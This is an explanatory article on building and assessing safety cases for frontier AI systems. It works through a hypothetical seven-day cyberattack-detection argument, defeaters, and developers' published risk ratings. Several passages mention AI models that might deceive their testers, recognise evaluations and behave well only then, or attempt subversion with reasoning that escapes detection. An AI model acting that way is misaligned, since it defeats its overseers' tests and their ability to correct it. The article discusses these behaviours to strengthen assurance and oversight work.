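# Qualitative and Quantitative Ways of Reducing Uncertainty in Safety Arguments for AI Systems

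## Safety arguments and where their uncertainty lies

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method took formal shape in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists the automotive sector, healthcare and high-rise building among the fields that have since adopted it. The broader term "assurance case" covers arguments about any critical property of a system, such as security.

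Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, has grown since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as specific to one setting in which developers train or deploy the system. A case for a model that customers use through a company's servers therefore does not cover the same model once anyone can download it. Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI literature for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They point out that in aerospace, the case for an engine draws on decisions engineers made throughout its development as well as on the final tests.

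A safety case normally concludes with an unqualified claim, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Whoever has to approve the deployment will want to know how far to trust that claim. Reviewers can help assess this qualitatively by raising objections, which the developer answers with further claims or evidence. Assessors can also quantify confidence in the claim by assigning degrees of confidence to parts of the argument and calculating a figure for the whole.

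### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. The top claim is the conclusion of the argument. It is supported by levels of subclaims, each more specific than the one above. The lowest subclaims, called leaf claims, rest directly on evidence instead of on further claims. Evidence can be a test result, a mathematical proof, an audit or expert opinion. Reasoning steps connect the claims to each other and to the evidence.

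Many authors draw the result as a tree, in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation for an argument about cyber misuse and relies mainly on two kinds of reasoning step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, the developer replaces "the AI system is poor at discovering software vulnerabilities" with "the AI system fails a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks". If the tasks are unlike real attacks, the system could fail them and still be dangerous. The developer therefore adds a side-claim stating the condition under which the step is justified, which here is that the tasks and the test set-up are representative of real use.

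Side-claims also determine whether a step is deductive, so that true subclaims guarantee the parent claim, or inductive, so that they only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give an example from software testing in *Assurance 2.0*. Three subclaims support the claim that the testing is sound: the method for judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software that will actually run. Even if all three are true, something else could still have gone wrong. Adding the side-claim that there are no other threats to the soundness of the testing makes the step deductive. This side-claim makes the gap in the logic explicit, and the developer must then find evidence that the side-claim is true.

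### A seven-day limit on novel attacks

The template of Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument, an argument intended to show that the AI system lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. The template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques, and novel ones, which use AI capabilities in ways nobody has seen yet. A developer can list the conventional attacks and test the system on the relevant skills. No such list exists for novel attacks, so this branch of the argument relies on watching for them after deployment and reacting. Three kinds of evidence support this branch: evidence of adequate monitoring, a protocol for revising the safety case when new risks appear, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline.

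Feakins and colleagues object that the claim about novel attacks rests directly on this evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had already worked out what such an argument might look like, adding time limits and side-claims. They stress that the details are hypothetical and that the result is not a strong argument, but it is small enough to analyze completely.

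| Part | Wording | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Parent claim | Detecting a novel type of cyberattack and taking the AI system offline takes at most 7 days | The three subclaims and the side-claim on sequence |
| Detection subclaim | Incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within 1 day | Evidence about incident monitoring |
| Revision subclaim | The revision protocol ensures an updated safety case within 5 days of detection | Evidence about the revision protocol |
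| Removal subclaim | The AI system goes offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false | Successful tests of the emergency protocol |
| Side-claim on sequence | The three activities follow one another without delay | Needs its own support |
| Side-claim on testing | The tests of the emergency protocol are representative of real conditions | Needs its own support |

The detection and revision subclaims each have a side-claim too. An assessor therefore has to make seven judgements: how well the evidence supports each of the three subclaims, whether each of the three side-claims holds, and whether the sequence is as described.

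The seven-day limit matters because of a neighbouring branch of the argument, where Barrett and colleagues claim that a novel AI-enabled attack will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. They derive this, by substitution, from the historical claim that no past novel attack caused losses above that sum in the seven days after its detection. The historical claim starts counting at detection, while the parent claim in the table includes the time that detection takes, so the historical claim does not cover damage done before anyone noticed the attack.

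### Where doubt enters

Most of the doubt about the detection subclaim concerns the evidence for it. Barrett and colleagues cite as counterevidence earlier novel attacks, made without AI, that stayed hidden for many weeks, and they point to the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware as cases of exploitation that went undetected for a long time. Attackers also work to avoid detection. The subclaim is harder still to support because it covers "all" attacks. A monitoring team can show how quickly it found the attacks it detected, but its log doesn't include the ones it missed, so the log can look good even when the detection rate is poor.

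Doubt about the reasoning step is different because it remains even if every subclaim is true. The deadlines of one, five and one days add up to exactly seven, which leaves no time for delays between them. If executives need two days to convene after the revision team has finished, each team can meet its own deadline and the system still comes down on day nine. The side-claim on sequence rules out this possibility, which makes the step valid. Whether the side-claim is true is a factual question about how the company works.

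The wording of the removal subclaim also matters. Its one-day clock starts when the top claim becomes false, which may happen as soon as a new kind of attack becomes possible, long before anyone knows. The seven-day total holds only if the clock starts instead when the revised safety case shows that the top claim is false. Barrett and colleagues report that they sometimes had trouble determining exactly what terms in the original template meant, and they suggest standard sentence patterns for claims as a remedy.

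The removal subclaim also depends on assumed conditions of use. A company may have rehearsed its emergency protocol and switched the system off within hours each time. In a real emergency, the same people would be under pressure to keep a profitable service running, and Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives against a shutdown. The rehearsal results would then be accurate but unrepresentative of a real emergency. The assumed conditions do not hold for a model with openly available weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have made.

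Logically, a side-claim is another premise, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) concede in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that an author could write it as an ordinary subclaim. They keep it separate because such conditions are often the main source of the remaining doubt, and reviewers examine them better when they are clearly visible.

### Lack of knowledge and chance

Both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty occur in all these places. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of whether the evidence for some property is conclusive. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world and remains even when the process is fully understood. Their example is the number of sensors that fail during a mission.

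In the seven-day argument, the time a competent team needs to shut the system down varies between incidents, depending on the hour and who is on call. This variation is aleatoric. A hundred drills would measure it precisely but would not reduce it. To reduce it, the company has to change the process, for instance by staffing a night shift. The uncertainty about whether the monitoring would recognise a new kind of attack is epistemic. More drills help less here than one would hope, because the people who design them can only include attacks they have thought of.

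Much of the uncertainty in safety arguments is epistemic. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that we can rarely be certain of a safety claim about software, so expert judgement will remain part of such arguments.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Some claims contain a probability, such as "The chance of serious harm in a year is below 1 in 10,000", but they are still either true or false. Confidence is an assessor's degree of belief that the claim is true, which can be expressed as a second probability. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright make this distinction in *Confidence*, where they define a dependability case as supporting a claim "at a particular level of confidence".

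Barrett and colleagues offer a comparison with weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts sunshine for tomorrow and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, a listener who expects that record to continue can have 95% confidence in the forecast. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, and it would apply in the same way to a forecast that itself contained a percentage.

The two numbers combine, and the confidence can easily matter more. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the chance of serious harm is at most 1 in 10,000. If the claim is false, the case sets no limit on the chance of harm, and a cautious assessor may assume the worst, a chance of 1. The overall probability of harm is then at most

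0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.0501,

or about 1 in 20. Tightening the claim to 1 in a million, at the same confidence, leaves the result at about 0.05. Raising confidence in the original claim to 99% brings it down to about 0.01. The worst-case assumption is severe, but the calculation shows how little an impressive figure inside a claim is worth when the argument for it is shaky.

In what Bloomfield and Rushby call internal assessment, the top claim includes a probability, which the evidence and the steps of the argument have to establish. In external assessment, the top claim is unconditional, and assessors estimate from outside the argument how strongly to believe it and the claims beneath it. For example, "Monitoring detects at least 95% of novel attacks within one day" is a claim for internal assessment, and an assessor who is 80% confident in it has made an external assessment. The two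 can be combined, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible to treat aleatoric uncertainty internally and epistemic uncertainty externally. Barrett and colleagues add indirect assessment, where a developer follows an engineering standard that ties levels of rigour to levels of risk. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have such standards, but in 2025 Barrett and colleagues knew of none for frontier AI.

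How confident an assessor can be in a claim depends partly on how strong the claim is. If claim A implies claim B, then B is true whenever A is, so P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, detection within one day implies detection within thirty. An assessor might give the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.95 (the numbers are invented). Similarly, "the probability of cyber harm above $1 billion is no more than 1%" is a weaker claim than "the system poses no cyber risk", and easier to believe.

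Weakening a subclaim increases confidence in it but reduces the support it gives the parent claim. If detection can take 30 days, the three activities can take up to 36 days, so the parent claim about seven days no longer follows. The claim about losses over seven days also no longer covers the whole period in which the system stays online. The developer has to weaken the parent claim as well, or find the missing time elsewhere. Weakening a claim too far can make it useless for a deployment decision, even if everyone accepts it.

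### The two approaches

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) divides methods for assessing confidence into qualitative and quantitative. Qualitative methods rely on expert judgement and the search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. Quantitative methods use mathematics or statistics to produce a numerical value. The distinction depends on how doubt is treated, not on the type of evidence, so a reviewer who argues about what a test score of 83% means is working qualitatively.

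In the qualitative approach, a reviewer might object to the detection subclaim because past attacks stayed hidden for weeks. The developer then revises the argument, adding evidence from automated analysis of criminal chat forums to the threat reports that companies share with one another. The reviewer accepts that this answers part of the objection, and both sides record the remaining concern that some attacks may take longer than a day to surface.

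A quantitative assessor would look at the same evidence and state a probability that the subclaim is true. Barrett and colleagues use 0.6 as an illustration, which leaves a doubt of 0.4. The assessor then combines this figure with those for the other subclaims and the side-claims to calculate a degree of confidence in the parent claim.

The qualitative and quantitative approaches overlap. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby recommended that assessors think about evidence in terms of conditional probabilities but usually settle for "low", "medium" or "high". Their method, Assurance 2.0, also allows explicit numbers, and the 2025 report specifies when to calculate them. Assessors first check that the argument is sound, meaning that they accept its premises as true and that its conclusion follows from them. They then look for defeaters, and only afterwards calculate confidence. In the seven-day argument,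 an assessor who skipped the first check could assign careful probabilities to all three subclaims without noticing that the executives need two days to convene.

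## Adding claims and evidence to an argument

A developer who learns that a claim is weakly supported can state and defend a hidden assumption, add another kind of evidence, replace poor evidence with better evidence, or make a weaker claim. The developer can also write a second argument explaining why readers should trust the first. Each of these changes removes a particular doubt but usually introduces a new one.

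We can illustrate adding claims and evidence with the detection subclaim of the seven-day argument, that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. In this invented example, the developer starts with a single drill, in which another team in the company stages an attack of a kind the monitoring staff have never seen. The staff notice it after nine hours. The drill shows only that they caught one staged attack, so the developer is still assuming that they would detect all novel cyberattacks within a day.

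### Stating the hidden assumption

The developer first adds the side-claim that the drill represents real incidents. This gives reviewers something to check, although it does not improve the monitoring or the evidence. The claim is still hard to check in this wording, because a drill can resemble a real attack in some respects and differ in others. The developer can make it more useful by naming the respects that affect how long detection takes: the staff had no warning, the shift had its normal strength, the staged attack ran among ordinary customer traffic, and the attackers tried to hide. Duty rosters, the drill plan and interviews can support these points. If the shift leader knew the date, the side-claim is false, and the nine hours are weak evidence of how long it would take to detect a real attack.

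If the support holds up, there is less reason to think that the staging produced the result. But the side-claim is also open to doubt, because nobody can compare a drill with attacks they haven't seen. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe many highly automated systems as working in an "open context", an environment that engineers cannot specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. The environment can also change over time and produce conditions that the designers never considered. A drill that was representative in March may not be in October, after attackers have changed their methods.

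The drill is also only one trial, however realistic it was. A monitoring team that catches half of novel attacks within a day would have a 50% chance of passing it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give an example of the support a side-claim needs. An argument uses a list of hazards from an earlier analysis. The argument does not repeat the analysis, but it must cite evidence that a competent team carried it out by accepted practice.

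AI developers also make claims of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". One reason it gave was that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. It also did not believe that the model's capacity for deception was enough to invalidate the evidence. This second belief is a side-claim, because a model that could deceive its testers might pass every test and still have dangerous goals. Anthropic needs to support this belief separately, using evidence other than tests that a deceptive model could manipulate.

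### Adding a second line of evidence

Next the developer turns to the company's incident records, which list twelve attacks over two years. The staff found eleven of them within a day of the first malicious activity. Because these attacks were real, the records help address the worry that drills are artificial.

All twelve recorded attacks, however, used well-understood techniques, and the drill, which used a new one, was staged. The subclaim is about real attacks that use new techniques, and the developer has no direct evidence about those. Using the drill and the records together to support the subclaim requires the further assumption, which may well be false, that an attacker with a new technique and strong reasons to hide is no harder to find than a colleague with a new technique or a criminal with an old one.

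How much a second line of evidence helps also depends on its role in the argument. If the drill and the records could each support the subclaim alone, the subclaim still holds if one turns out to be worthless. If the subclaim needs both, the developer has added another way for the argument to fail. Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence might improve where several diverse sub-arguments support a single claim, but their own fragment was not structured this way.

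Diverse evidence is hard to get, because two lines of evidence may share a flaw. In the example, the same monitoring system produced both the drill result and the records. An attack spread thinly over a thousand customer accounts might trigger no alert. Colleagues who design a drill around the alerts they know about would be unlikely to stage such an attack, and the records would not contain it, since nobody found it. Both lines of evidence would then support the same wrong conclusion. A simple formula can combine two lines of evidence, but it assumes that they are independent.

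The developer can look for evidence from outside the company, such as reports from victims, the police or other companies, and count the attacks it first heard about this way as ones its own monitoring missed. If there were four, the detection record falls from eleven out of twelve (92%) to eleven out of sixteen (69%). This count still leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered.

### Replacing weak evidence

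The original drill remains the weakest part of the argument, so the developer hires an outside firm to replace it with ten unannounced drills over six months, each with a different design. This addresses the concern that staff had been warned about the original drill and makes a lucky result much less likely.

The staff catch nine of the ten within a day. The tenth, which the firm spread over many accounts, takes them three days. This better evidence counts against the subclaim. The developer's work on the side-claim that the drills represent real attacks makes the bad result harder to dismiss. If reviewers have accepted that side-claim, one slow detection is enough to refute a subclaim about "all" attacks.

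A developer who can replace evidence freely can also select favorable results, for example by dropping the failed tenth drill as "unrealistic" and keeping the nine successes. Reviewers can guard against this by agreeing in advance on what counts as a fair drill. They can also ask the developer to keep a record of discarded results and the reasons for discarding them.

### Narrowing the claim

The developer can now improve the monitoring or narrow the subclaim. For example, it could claim only that incident monitoring detects, within one day, all novel cyberattacks that run through a single customer account. The slow drill does not contradict this claim, because the attack in that drill used many accounts.

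The doubt now applies to the parent claim, which still covers every novel attack. The developer therefore needs another subclaim for attacks that use many accounts, which might be that monitoring detects them within three days. The evidence for this is one drill. The deadlines would then total 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 days, and to bring the total back to seven, the developer would have to revise its safety case in three days instead of five.

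Narrowing a claim is also riskier when attackers can adapt to it. A carmaker that has not tested its automated driving system in snow can exclude snow from the claim and have the system refuse to start in it. Excluding snow does not change how often it snows, but attackers who learn that the company catches single-account attacks quickly will switch to many accounts, so the share of attacks outside the claim may grow after the developer narrows it.

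Redefining a term can also change a claim's meaning without changing its wording. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem about Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and development. Anthropic changed the threshold, presenting the change as a clarification, and concluded that Opus 4.8 did not cross it. According to the critique, the change raised the threshold, so the result doesn't establish whether the model crosses the old one. Anyone who weakens a claim should therefore show the old and new versions side by side and explain the change.

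### Writing a separate confidence argument

By this stage the detection subclaim has become two subclaims, with ten drills, a set of records, outside reports and several side-claims. Hawkins and colleagues (2011) proposed splitting such material into two connected arguments. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) explain in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that the main argument gives the basic reasons why the system is safe, and a confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the main one. The two connect at assurance claim points, which appear as shaded rectangles on the links of the main diagram. The split is meant to keep the main argument easy to understand while leaving the detail available to anyone who wants to examine it.

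In the example, the main argument would show the subclaim on single-account attacks with the drills and the records beneath it. A rectangle on the link from the drills would lead to a confidence argument with three claims: the outside firm chose its attacks without seeing the alert rules, the monitoring staff had no advance notice, and the staff could not edit the recorded times. A rectangle on the link from the records would lead to the search for attacks the company had missed.

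This makes the reasons for trusting each link explicit without crowding the diagram, but important doubts may end up where few people read them. The most contested question in the fragment is probably whether the drills resemble real attacks, and an executive who looks only at the main diagram will see a small rectangle in its place. Bloomfield and Rushby put side-claims in the main argument, which seems the better place for any that could overturn the conclusion. Routine matters, such as the accuracy of the clocks, can go in the confidence argument.

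The two arguments also have to stay consistent, so when the ten drills replace the original one, somebody has to rewrite the confidence argument for that link. Diemert and colleagues report that Hawkins and colleagues have since described a variant, operational claim points, for arguments about why a case remains valid while the system operates. This variant would suit the claim that the drills are representative, which needs rechecking whenever attackers change their methods.

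### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, which describes the company's tests and its judgement of the risks. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (model behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low".

| Date of system card | Models | Rating | Stated grounds |
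|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview | Comparison with Claude Fable 5; no new concerning alignment properties |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low | More uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Remains low | The company's August 2026 risk report |

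The July verdict on Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the verdict with its qualification about earlier models. Such a comparison saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.

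The rating changed before Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributed the change to the company's "increased uncertainty" after the incident disclosures. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred to the risk report for the reasoning.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model achieved the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. External evaluators, including the research organisation METR, also tested it before release. Yet the rating did not return to "very low". A plausible explanation is that the incidents raised doubts about how well tests predict behaviour, which a higher score on the same kind of test does little to settle. Anthropic did add longer tasks, impossible tasks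 and scenarios modelled on real incidents, while acknowledging that the testing still has limits. The new scenarios make the tests more like real use, but they can only include the kinds of incident that somebody has already noticed.

After counterevidence appeared, the company weakened its claim from "very low" to "low" and gave the reason, which is how a claim should be weakened.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims behind the rating, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that "threat modeling is sufficient". The last of these closes the same kind of gap as the side-claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the testing.

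The third claim is that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- The specific training processes used for these models make it "somewhat unlikely" that they produced it.
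- The alignment assessment of the models makes it "unlikely".

None of the four subclaims supports a rating of "very unlikely" on its own, so that rating has to come from combining them. This is reasonable if they could fail separately. However, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may notice they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would make the alignment assessment look better than it should. If earlier models did the same, the company's experience with them would be misleading too. Combining the subclaims therefore adds less support the more they rely on the same kind of test.

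Anthropic expresses the ratings and the eight claims in words and gives no probability for either verdict. Readers can see that confidence fell between July and September, but they cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold. They also cannot tell how much less likely "very unlikely" is meant to be than the "unlikely" used in the subclaims beneath it.

### OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews

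OpenAI has published guidelines for its safety arguments and for who reviews them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, the company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training and not to internal or external deployment.

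According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require another team member to write a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must activate a plan for pausing all the runs it affects.

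OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes a wider process. It reports that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before people outside the company can use it. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because more time was needed to meet its safety standards.

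Stage reviews narrow the claim a company has to support. At the research stage, it only has to argue that the model is safe in an isolated environment, so the argument relies less on the model being aligned. Approval at that stage does not justify public release, because the model would no longer be isolated. Each later review needs new evidence or a side-claim explaining why the old evidence still applies to the wider use.

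In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have a team of six at the company for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The strength of the evidence for the second and third claims depends on the fourth, because finding no subversive reasoning proves little if it could go unnoticed, just as a clean incident log proves little when the monitoring misses attacks.

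OpenAI writes that its requirements give it "greater confidence to safely move forward", but does not quantify that confidence. The September guidelines do recommend thresholds for blocking a run when models too often recognise that they are being tested, The Indian Express reports. Such thresholds set a standard for the evidence without giving a probability that the safety case is right.

### When to stop adding

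At first, only one drill supported the detection subclaim, and each repair has added something that itself needs support. The claim that the outside firm worked independently needs evidence, perhaps the firm's contract. Someone could then ask whether the firm's hope of further business made it lenient, and the method doesn't specify when such questions should stop.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the developer may stop adding to the case when it is so well supported, and reasonable objections so thoroughly considered, that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Under this rule, the developer can skip many small questions, such as whether a clock was two minutes slow when the staff found the attack after nine hours. The rule helps less with novel attacks, where people disagree about which doubts are credible.

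Developers cannot close some gaps in a safety argument by writing more. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an assurance case cannot create the reasons why a system is safe, which must come from how engineers conceived and designed it. They warn that it may be infeasible to find such reasons afterwards for systems that use machine learning, because these systems lack the structure and design that could supply them. A developer can describe the tests of such a model in full and still be unable to say why it will behave well in situations the tests did not cover.

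Adding claims and evidence can make an argument too long. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a tutorial example by Holloway in which a father wants an argument that his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want statistics and risk factors for young male drivers, but including all of these would overwhelm the argument. They propose keeping such knowledge in separate documents, which specialists check by the usual methods of their field. The argument then only has to show that the material is suitable and correctly applied. This works well for established methods of testing software, but a new way of staging AI-enabled attacks has no comparable record, so reviewers would still have to examine it in detail.

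Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on real assurance cases and found that the additional work was one barrier to assessing confidence. Reviewers can make a long case manageable with Holloway and Wasson's iTest method, in which they isolate each small argument and ask whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable. After a change, they have to repeat this for both the changed argument and the steps above it. In the example, a reviewer might accept detection within three days, revision within five and removal within one, but would see that the total is now nine days only by rechecking the parent claim.

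## Finding and answering objections

So far, the developer of the seven-day argument has mostly chosen which doubts to work on. In the defeater method, people looking for faults make much of that choice. They record each objection in the argument itself, and the top claim counts as unsupported until the developer refutes the objection, revises the argument or the system, or knowingly accepts the remaining doubt.

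Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* applied this to assurance cases in 2013, in an approach known as eliminative argumentation. On their view, a successful test supports a claim only by removing a reason to doubt it, so the assessor has to know which reason the test removes.

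They sort defeaters into three kinds and illustrate them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The last column of the table applies the same kinds to the subclaim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.

| Kind | What it challenges | Tweety | Detection subclaim (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Tweety is a penguin | A customer reports a novel attack that ran unnoticed for three weeks |
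| Undermining | A piece of evidence | Tweety is really a bat | The monitoring staff could edit the times recorded in the drills |
| Undercutting | A reasoning step | Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is too young | Real attackers hide better than the people who stage the drills |

An undercutting defeater is the easiest to overlook, because the evidence can be accurate and the claim can still be false.

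### Who looks for objections

People who build a safety case for their own system want it to succeed, and Barrett and colleagues expect this to affect what they test and how they interpret the results. For example, a team making an inability argument might choose unusually hard tasks, see the AI system fail them, and conclude that it is harmless without learning whether it could do easier ones. Barrett and colleagues include this case in their checklist for developers, and their remedy is to replace the hard task with an easier one.

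Their more general remedy is to assign people to argue against the safety case. The team that writes it goes first, for instance with a "pre-mortem", in which members imagine that the case has failed and ask for the most likely reason. Colleagues who had no part in writing it then look for what the team missed, and finally outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers do the same. The team revises the case after each round.

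Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. One person involved thought the reviewers found the risk partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Barrett and colleagues expect the opposing biases to fully or largely cancel out. That seems optimistic unless both sides have similar access to the facts. An outside reviewer who cannot see the company's alert rules can object only in general terms, and the developer can answer the same way. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines has the opposite weakness, because its writer is on the team and so knows the details but is less independent.

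Language models can also suggest objections. *CoDefeater* (2024) used two case studies to examine whether the models can help analysts find new defeaters. A reviewer still has to judge whether each suggestion matters, since investigating a long list of plausible objections takes time.

### Recording an objection

In Assurance 2.0, an objection can start as a vague doubt. A reviewer can attach a red oval to any part of the argument, with wording as loose as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone then investigates and either dismisses the doubt or turns it into a specific counterclaim supported by its own argument, called a subcase.

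The software for Assurance 2.0 treats every reasoning step as sound until somebody objects by adding a defeater. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) prefer this to having reviewers tick each step they approve, because a defeater, unlike a missing tick, records what is wrong. The drawback is that a step nobody has examined looks the same as one that ten reviewers have accepted.

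An objection recorded as a sentence in an oval leaves out a lot that a later reader needs. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers, sets out 16 criteria for good records, and presents a standard card designed to meet them. The card states what the objection challenges, why it matters, who raised it and their expertise, when and where it applies, and how the developer has responded. It also gives the objection's status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

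One of their cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably identifies all nearby hazards in the air. This assumes that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. The objection is that badly calibrated sensors can make correlated errors, and combining the sensors amplifies these errors. The drone then wavers between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it, as happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed response is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but this option is not available on every airframe.

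A reader can also see from the card that the response is too narrow. Keeping the camera away from the sun helps with glare, but the card also lists partial cloud and radar clutter as conditions for the problem. It therefore records that the drone may still miss other aircraft, and the card's status remains open.

Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". The card prompts its author to describe how the failure would happen, but it cannot make anyone raise the most important objections. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", where a developer makes the case look robust by leaving out serious objections or filling the record with minor ones. They have tried the cards on two systems, a drone and a molecular program, but have not yet studied how practitioners use them.

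### Refuting or sustaining a defeater

A developer refutes a defeater by showing that it is false. They can raise a second defeater against the first or against part of its subcase, or produce evidence that contradicts it. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that simply denying the defeater achieves nothing, because the negation of "not A" is just A again.

Suppose a reviewer doubts, as Barrett and colleagues do, that the company would follow its emergency protocol under pressure, because executives must approve a shutdown and might hesitate. The developer could answer with access records and drill results showing that the engineer on call can shut the system down alone, which would contradict the premise that executives must approve. This would be a better answer than an assurance that the executives would act responsibly, which does not refute the objection. The reviewer might reply that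 an engineer would hesitate too, but that is a new objection and needs its own answer.

If the evidence supports the objection, the defeater is sustained. The developer must then change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt if it is small enough. After a change, the old objection no longer applies, but Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping it in the file, marked as addressed, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see how it was handled. They also allow a developer to mark a defeater as addressed without completing the refutation, as long as the developer explains why. This saves tedious work, but reviewers need to check those explanations.

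The effect of a sustained defeater on the claim it targets depends on how the defeater is worded. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim, for example "monitoring does not detect all novel cyberattacks within one day". An exploratory defeater only gives a reason to doubt the claim, for example "past novel attacks stayed hidden for weeks". That statement can be true even if this company's monitoring is better than the monitoring that missed those attacks.

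| State of the defeater | Claim targeted by an exploratory defeater | Claim targeted by an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Assessed as if the defeater were absent | True |
| Unresolved | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Sustained | Unsupported | False |

When a claim is in doubt or found to be false, every higher claim that relies on it becomes unsupported, up to the top claim, but not necessarily false. For example, if reviewers accept the slow tenth drill as representative, it sustains the exact defeater and the detection subclaim is false. The parent claim about seven days could still be true, because quicker revision could make up the lost time. Assurance 2.0 rates the parent claim unsupported because the argument no longer shows that it is true. Inferring that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

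Exact defeaters also let a developer write a whole case as an eliminative argument. The developer attaches "the system is unsafe" to the top claim, lists the ways the system could be unsafe, and refutes each one. Bloomfield and Rushby support this but prefer positive arguments. The list may be incomplete, in which case the developer has shown only that the system is safe from the listed dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that ordinary safety cases that divide an argument by hazard have much the same problem.

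### Doubts the developer accepts

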